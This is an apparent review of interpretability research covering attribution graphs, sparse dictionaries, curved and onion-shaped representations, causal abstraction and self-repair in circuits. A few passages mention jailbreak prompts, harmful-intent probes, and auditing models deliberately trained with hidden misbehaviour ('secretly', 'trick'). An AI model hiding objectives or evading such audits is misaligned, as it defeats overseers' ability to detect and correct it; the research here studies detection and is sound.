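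3. They draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active latent, each error term and each likely output. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target.
4. They prune the graph. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph for this prompt, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to latents that promote "DAG". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that can build such graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

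An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It shows where the dictionary's predictions were wrong and how the error affected later nodes, but not what the model computed there or why.

### How much of a graph is error?

Ameisen and colleagues compute a replacement score by first scaling the absolute weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A random walk then goes backwards from the output, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its scaled weight. The walk must end at a token or an error node, the only nodes without inputs. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token.

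In a representative comparison on an 18-layer model, with 10 million latents each, the score was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders, which predict a single layer. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Completeness measures how much of the input to the influential nodes does not come from error nodes.

Cross-layer transcoders seem to get better replacement scores than ordinary ones largely because their paths have fewer steps. On one prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If each step has a fixed chance of avoiding an error node, 0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for ordinary ones, the scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. This estimate is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

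Those shortcuts may not exist in the model. On an analogy prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step chain through Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at the first layer. The ordinary transcoders also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph leaves this out despite its better score.

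The same method looks very different under the three measures of dark matter. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, yet error nodes accounted for 39% of the influence on the output in the representative graph. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on the transcoder's predictions without any error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half the prompts. They tested prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure. Anthropic's companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

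The errors can be concentrated where an auditor most needs an explanation. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request to write malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They attribute the error nodes to the prompt being unlike the transcoder's training data, which is likely to be true of many jailbreaks.

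Error terms also make a graph look more faithful than it is. They guarantee the right output on the original prompt, but they stay constant when the inputs change, while the missing computation in the real model would respond. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the graph and the real model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were still informative about individual connections. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

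### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Engels and colleagues found that restoring either part of the residual improved the model's language-modelling loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Variance is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a residual matters on average over ordinary text, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) shows that it can be a bad guide for a particular behaviour.

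The experiment uses the Jacobian lens, a method for finding directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say particular words. For each layer l, it computes

J_l = E[∂h_final/∂h_l]

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l would change the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The lens averages this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts to get J_l, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying J_l by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

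To get a vector for a concept, the paper asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. It then split this vector into the best combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

Next, the experimenters asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They replaced the chosen item's representation with that of an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. A trial succeeded if the new item reached the top five.

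| What they exchanged | Trials in which the new item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The lens components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

Preventing the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers eliminated even the 5%. A dictionary that reconstructed the remainder perfectly and missed the lens component would capture about 93% of the concept vector's variance, but almost none of what lets the model name the concept.

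The experimenters rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the result compares the effects of directions per unit of length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The difference would presumably be smaller at natural sizes. The lens also selects directions by their effect on words, and the task was to say a word, so the remainder may matter more for other tasks. The paper gives examples in which the model continued a text in the right tense although "past" wasn't among the top lens readings.

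The lens itself is an approximation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy token positions corrupt its average, and that a version that discards most of them reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication, on an open model, of some of the original findings.

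### Steering and detecting named concepts

If a dictionary leaves out or misdivides much of what a model represents, it should do worse in practice than methods that avoid the dictionary. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the dictionaries' own latents, which should have favoured the dictionaries.

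In the detection test, each method had to recognise text that expresses a concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept's presence, instruction-following and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

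Most of the competing methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or instructing a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
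| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that the poor detection score was mostly due to the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But word counts did about as well, so the detection test doesn't require much understanding of the model. The better-chosen latents did not improve steering. As in the earlier probing experiments, a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at producing it, and the linear probe is the clearest example.

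In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a filter for influence on the output. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several of the forums, though prompting the model still worked better.

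The latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original automatic descriptions, so the gain came at least partly from the latents themselves, some of which steer much better than others. The comparison with LoRA is loose, however, because they took its score from AxBench instead of training it on their own concepts, and common forum topics may be easier to steer towards. They show that someone who already knows which concept they want, and has labelled text for it, can often find a useful latent.

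### Probing under difficult conditions

Dictionaries might be more useful where labelled data are scarce or unreliable. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong than an ordinary probe, which can combine thousands of activation entries and may fit accidental patterns in the training set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

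For each task, they built dictionary probes by picking the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and training a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Picking the method with the best test score would favor the larger set of methods by luck alone, so they picked the best method on separate validation data. They did this once with the dictionary probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on the test data.

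With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but selecting probes this way slightly lowered the average test score. Adding dictionary probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples, or when the share of positive examples was varied from 5 to 95%. When up to half the training labels were flipped, validation data would also have been unreliable, so a dictionary probe was compared directly with logistic regression. Again, it didn't help. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because they were in another language, dictionary probes often did worse than the baseline.

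A probe on latents never receives the residual, so it can't use any information there. Probes did better on dictionaries that let more latents fire and when they used more latents, which is consistent with the missing residual being part of the problem. The choice of latents mattered too. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model discard latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant, AUROC on the changed test data rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they examined. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

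In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Probes on latents did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect according to the notes in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

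In a discussion of that work, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't test whether dictionaries find the right concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise, because the experiment also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one the labels define. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that either the dictionary lacks the right concept or harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. That seems fair, though it doesn't settle which is true.

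### Finding concepts that nobody named

All these comparisons begin with a named concept and labelled examples, which gives supervised methods the advantage. Defenders reply that dictionaries are mainly useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. Jørgensen and Hansen's results don't test this claim, because their concepts came from the tags.

The reply is plausible, but dictionaries also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find spurious patterns and poor-quality labels in their datasets, then got similar results with simple methods that needed no dictionary. Marks says that searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative in an exercise where auditors had to find a model's hidden objective.

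The Jacobian lens is a newer competitor that needs neither labelled examples nor a trained dictionary. In two models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave, it brought up words that hinted at the hidden behaviour, including "reward" and "bias" in one and "secretly" and "trick" in the other. But in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, while a dictionary latent can in principle stand for something with no short name.

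Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where a researcher knows what is wrong but has no data that separate it from legitimate behaviour. In his example, a classifier learns to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender always go together. Without examples that separate the two, a researcher can't train a probe for gender alone, but can read the descriptions of the latents and remove the latents related to gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well here, which makes the demonstration less impressive. A harder test would need an unwanted concept that no list of words can identify, and a dictionary that captures that concept instead of leaving it in the residual.

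## What happens when a feature is not a single direction?

Researchers use probes to look for one direction per concept, and sparse dictionaries to look for a long list of directions. Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) follows Lewis Smith in distinguishing two forms of this hypothesis. The weak form holds that networks encode some concepts as directions in activation space, and the strong form holds that they encode all concepts this way. The probing and steering results described earlier support the weak form, but the claim that a good enough dictionary would leave nothing out requires the strong form.

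A concept can depart from the hypothesis in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- It may need several dimensions. A city's location takes two numbers, and a network could store latitude along one direction and longitude along another. This hardly threatens the hypothesis, because two ordinary features describe the location completely.
- It may lie on a curve. A single number t determines the activation, but the activation bends as t grows, as on the helix (cos t, sin t, t). A linear probe can still read t perfectly from the third coordinate, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network stores t along a straight line.
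- No linear readout may recover it. The earlier pair of rare features sharing one dimension is an example, because reading them accurately takes a ReLU.

Features of the first two kinds still lie within a small linear subspace, so linear methods can find them by searching for groups of directions. Linear methods can fail completely on features of the third kind.

### The weekday circle

The best-known curved feature is the week. Put Monday at angle 0 on a circle and let each later day add 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Going forward two days then turns every point by 102.9 degrees:

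(x, y) → (x cos 102.9° − y sin 102.9°, x sin 102.9° + y cos 102.9°)

Adding two days moves Monday from (1, 0) to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. It moves Saturday from 257.1 degrees to 360 degrees, which is Monday. The same rotation matrix works for every day, with no extra step for wrapping around the end of the week.

A sparse dictionary can represent the same seven points with seven latents, one pointing at each day, so that every day needs a single latent at strength 1. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart could also rebuild all seven points, but Tuesday would need two of them, at strengths 1.07 and 0.90, so the sparsity penalty favours seven. The latents' descriptions, "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, are all correct, but they leave out the order of the days, which is in the angles between the latents' directions. The directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and those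 for days three apart have a cosine of −0.90.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) used those angles to find circles without naming a concept first. In the simpler version of their method, they linked latents whose directions had a cosine above a threshold, then looked at what each connected group reconstructed by itself. With a threshold of 0.5, each day in the example above links to its two neighbours, so all seven form one group even though some point in nearly opposite directions. The researchers found the days, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles in GPT-2, and the days and months in Mistral 7B.

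They also defined a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent. A set of dog breeds, each with its own perpendicular direction, is reducible because the breeds are never active together. The circle of the seven days of the week is irreducible. Its coordinates depend on each other, since fixing x leaves at most two possible values of y. They are also active together for some days, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so no coordinate can be zero for more than two of the seven days.

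Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how closely they fit. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and don't know whether few exist or the method misses them. The definition also uses only the statistics of the activations. It counts seven mutually exclusive labels, such as the days of the week, as seven features if their directions are perpendicular but as one if they lie in a plane, whether or not the network treats the week as a single variable.

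### Does the model rotate the circle?

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give.

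They then fitted a plane in which the activations for the named days form a circle, moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. At layer 8, a plane taken from the dictionary worked nearly as well as the fitted one. When they applied both planes two layers earlier, the dictionary's plane still worked, but the fitted one had almost no effect.

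These tests show that later layers use the plane to identify the day named in the prompt. They don't show that the model adds two days by rotating the plane, and a related model uses another method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant subspace at layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from the months question into an addition prompt, made the model output 14, or oddly 114, and this worked in over 60% of cases. The subspace also represented 9 and 21 differently, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

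The circles in this computation have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle of period 10, 14 has the same angle as 4. The circle for the answer's day or month became readable at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Steering the model with the decimal circles required amplifying them tenfold, so later layers may also rely on something else. Still, someone who inferred modular arithmetic from the month circle would have described the wrong algorithm.

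It is also doubtful that the positions between days on the ring mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift on Llama-3.1-8B, but found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute, whereas a push of the same size along the part of the early–late shift outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

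When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the ring of days, later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, not around it. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of the uneven change in later layers comes from the model's outputs for the names of the days, and days of the week are discrete to begin with, so the result may not apply to something like colour. But it shows the risk of fitting a smooth curve through seven points and then interpreting the positions between them.

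### A circle made of separate words

A circle can arise even when a network has no concept of a cycle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Each month name is a separate yes-or-no feature. But in Wikipedia text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the other months also occur more often with their neighbors. In the compressed representation, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

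Overlap between correlated features can improve reconstruction. "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas", so the autoencoder reconstructs "Christmas" better if the two directions overlap. In a passage that mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. In the earlier toy model, by contrast, Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to be perpendicular and lie side by side only when there are too few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found both patterns in a small experiment that compressed twelve features with cyclic correlations. The features formed a circle in fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs in six to ten, and perpendicular directions in twelve.

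A linear decoder recovered the twelve month features from the full autoencoder with an R² of 0.98. If the features occupied only a plane, this accuracy would require two numbers to determine almost everything about which months a passage mentions, so the circle must be the most visible part of a higher-dimensional arrangement. Most words were harder to recover linearly. In a version with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a linear test with a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with the ReLU.

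Prieto and colleagues contrast features that record the presence of something with features that record a value. They trained a small network to tell whether one US city lies in a given direction from another, for example north-west. Every pair of cities occurs together equally often, so correlations can't produce a map, yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an R² of 0.98. The network was 93% accurate when only the two coordinate directions were kept and 22% accurate when they were removed. It forms this map because its task requires the coordinates.

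The causal tests on weekdays can't distinguish these accounts, because moving an activation between seven places has the same effect whether those places are seven labels or seven values of one variable. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues found are easier to reconcile with labels. But the autoencoder is far simpler than a language model, and a language model could inherit a circle from word statistics and then use it.

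### Counting characters along a curve

The clearest case of a model using a curve comes from line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. Manifolds are curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line. It has to do this from tokens alone, without seeing the page.

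A linear probe can read a feature accurately even when the feature is not a single direction. One such probe predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, yet when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. The curve allows a neuron or attention head to respond most strongly to counts near 50 and less to both 30 and 70, which is impossible along a straight line because a linear readout can only rise or fall. It also takes far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own.

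Removing the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Within those dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Attention heads compare the character count with the line width to estimate the space left on the line. The model then stores the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

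A dictionary covers the curve with ten latents, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Two are active at once for most counts, and together the ten reproduce the curve with slight kinks. The latents are accurate, but the researcher has to follow many of them and their interactions instead of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax, but they needed the latents to get started. They had first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

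Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how dictionaries represent such curves. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a few latents span the subspace that contains the curve, and the same few fire at every point on it. At the other extreme, each stretch of the curve has its own latent. The five dictionary designs they trained on Llama-3.1-8B typically fell between these extremes, with many partly redundant latents overlapping along the curve. Reconstructions kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others tracked the decade.

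A researcher who has only the latents must find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found clear groups when they sorted latents by whether they fire together or exclude each other, but not when they used the angles between directions, as Engels and colleagues had. This comparison covered only three concepts with three latents each. Bhalla and colleagues' method also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

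Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves explain several known failures of dictionaries, including latents that change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose also proposed this explanation for the changing latents. It is plausible for some latents, but it can't account for absorption, because Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption occurs even when features are ordinary perpendicular directions.

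### Onion representations

Csordás and colleagues found a case that, unlike the evidence above, refutes the hypothesis that features lie in linear subspaces. They trained gated recurrent networks to memorise and repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks are an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single hidden vector. There were 30 possible tokens, and even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

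Small networks store a token's position as a magnitude. If e(a) is the vector for token a, the sequence b, a, c becomes something like

h = e(b) + 0.1 e(a) + 0.01 e(c)

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token whose vector contributes most to its hidden state h, subtracts that vector, and repeats the process for the next token. Similarly, 0.274 contains the digits 2, 7 and 4, but no linear function returns the middle digit of every three-digit decimal. To change the second token from a to d, a researcher has to add 0.1(e(d) − e(a)) to h, where e gives a token's vector. This requires knowing the scale as well as the direction.

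Csordás and colleagues tested this by trying to change chosen tokens in the stored sequence. They first searched for a separate linear subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and finally tried the onion edit.

| Size of hidden vector | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
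| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence for onions in the small networks is that the onion edit works while both linear searches fail. The last column alone would prove little, because the edit also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position. Probes that read the whole sequence at once, including non-linear ones, also failed on the small networks, and only probes that peeled off one token at a time succeeded.

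This refutes the strong hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Onion representations suit a memory that the network reads in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test for them in a transformer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. However, nearly all the methods used to look for causal variables search only for linear subspaces.

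### If any map is allowed

To find features that are not single directions, researchers can also search for non-linear representations, but this can make the search meaningless. Many of the causal tests above rely on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making matching changes inside the network. In the standard test, a researcher trains a rotation of the activations, copies some of the rotated coordinates from one run into another, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Feucht and colleagues used this method to locate the sums, and Csordás and colleagues used a version of it for their linear searches.

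Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map may replace the rotation. They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then fits almost any network that solves it. Roughly, the argument goes like this:

1. If a layer gives every input a different activation, the activation identifies the input.
2. A sufficiently complex map can therefore work out the input, run the algorithm itself, and write the algorithm's variables into separate coordinates.
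3. After the researcher swaps some coordinates between runs, the inverse map has to turn the new combination back into an activation. If the layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, the map can pick one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

The map carries out the algorithm itself, so the test succeeds whatever the network computes. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, as all strings of text are, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

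The problem went further in experiments than in the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used the name-copying task and a simple algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer non-linear map, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to a language model of 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including before training, when its weights were random. They also matched it to smaller models that never learn the task. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, certain variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer when they used linear maps, but more powerful maps found them in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the map.

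One reply is that these maps overfit. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. A map that finds where a model stores the order of names should work for any names, so testing on new names is a strong check and easy to add. But the maps had passed an ordinary test on new sentences that reused the training names, so a researcher has to think of the right kind of new data.

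Another reply is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, which suggests that the map measured something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model. The restriction would also rule out nonlinear features such as onions in advance. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to probing researchers' unsettled dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

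The onion experiment suggests a more practical compromise of allowing a non-linear map only when it expresses a specific hypothesis. For a hidden vector of length 64, the onion edit has about 2,200 adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than the linear search that failed on the same networks. It can only rescale token vectors by position, so it cannot run an algorithm of its own. When Csordás and colleagues stopped the scale from changing exponentially with position, which is the core of the hypothesis, accuracy dropped from 87% to 21%.

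## What goes wrong when a computation is spread over many components?

A circuit claim assigns a behaviour to particular components, so it can be wrong even when every feature involved is a simple direction. The most closely studied example is the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced head by head in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Researchers call it indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave".

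### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name, "Mary", minus the raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen connections. For each of the model's 144 heads, they took the output from a prompt with three unrelated names and let it affect the final scores without passing through other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused large drops in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence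 the name movers, then the heads that influence those, and arrived at this account:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this signal to the last token, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that make the right answer less likely. To score its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of the heads outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness, the ratio of the two, is 87%. They left every MLP in place, so the 87% is the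 score for the 26 heads plus all the MLPs in the network. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

The account also predicts errors when "Mary" is repeated as well, since the model is supposed to work by detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

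### Redundant heads

Ablating a head can understate its contribution when other heads make up for the loss. Suppose a head adds 3 units to the logit difference, and a later head adds 2 extra units whenever the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the difference by only 1, a third of what it normally contributes. If either of two heads can produce the behavior alone, ablating just one has no effect, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time will discard both. Ablating them together would reveal the mistake, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test and 487,344 groups of three.

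When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the name-copying circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had looked much like name movers before the knockout.

A faithfulness score can't detect missing backups, because a circuit with only one of two redundant parts can still reproduce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. This held when the removed heads were random or all of one type. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose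 removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but the completeness test revealed its missing parts much more easily. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the less complete circuit.

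### How much do later components compensate?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though damage can spread to later layers. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later components restored about 70% of the lost score.

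Part of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs that normally push the top answer down, and that pushed less when that answer was already weaker. These processes look the same in an ablation experiment, but they differ in whether the removed component normally affects the output. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is the response of later components. If f is always −x, the output is 0 whether or not x is there, so x never affects it. If f is 0 in ordinary runs and replaces x when x is missing, the output doesn't change either, although x normally determines it.

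Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it, though dropout may still contribute in GPT-2.

In the name-copying task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two heads that suppress the right answer. When the name movers are removed, these heads attend less to the name and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and promote it.

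*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. It defines self-repair as the change in the right token's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

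Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a useful head usually makes the vector shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If s is the original score and ΔD the change in the head's direct effect, the score changes by

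(S/S′ − 1)s + (S/S′)ΔD

If s = 15, ΔD = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in a small model, the vector shrank on 91% of the relevant tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

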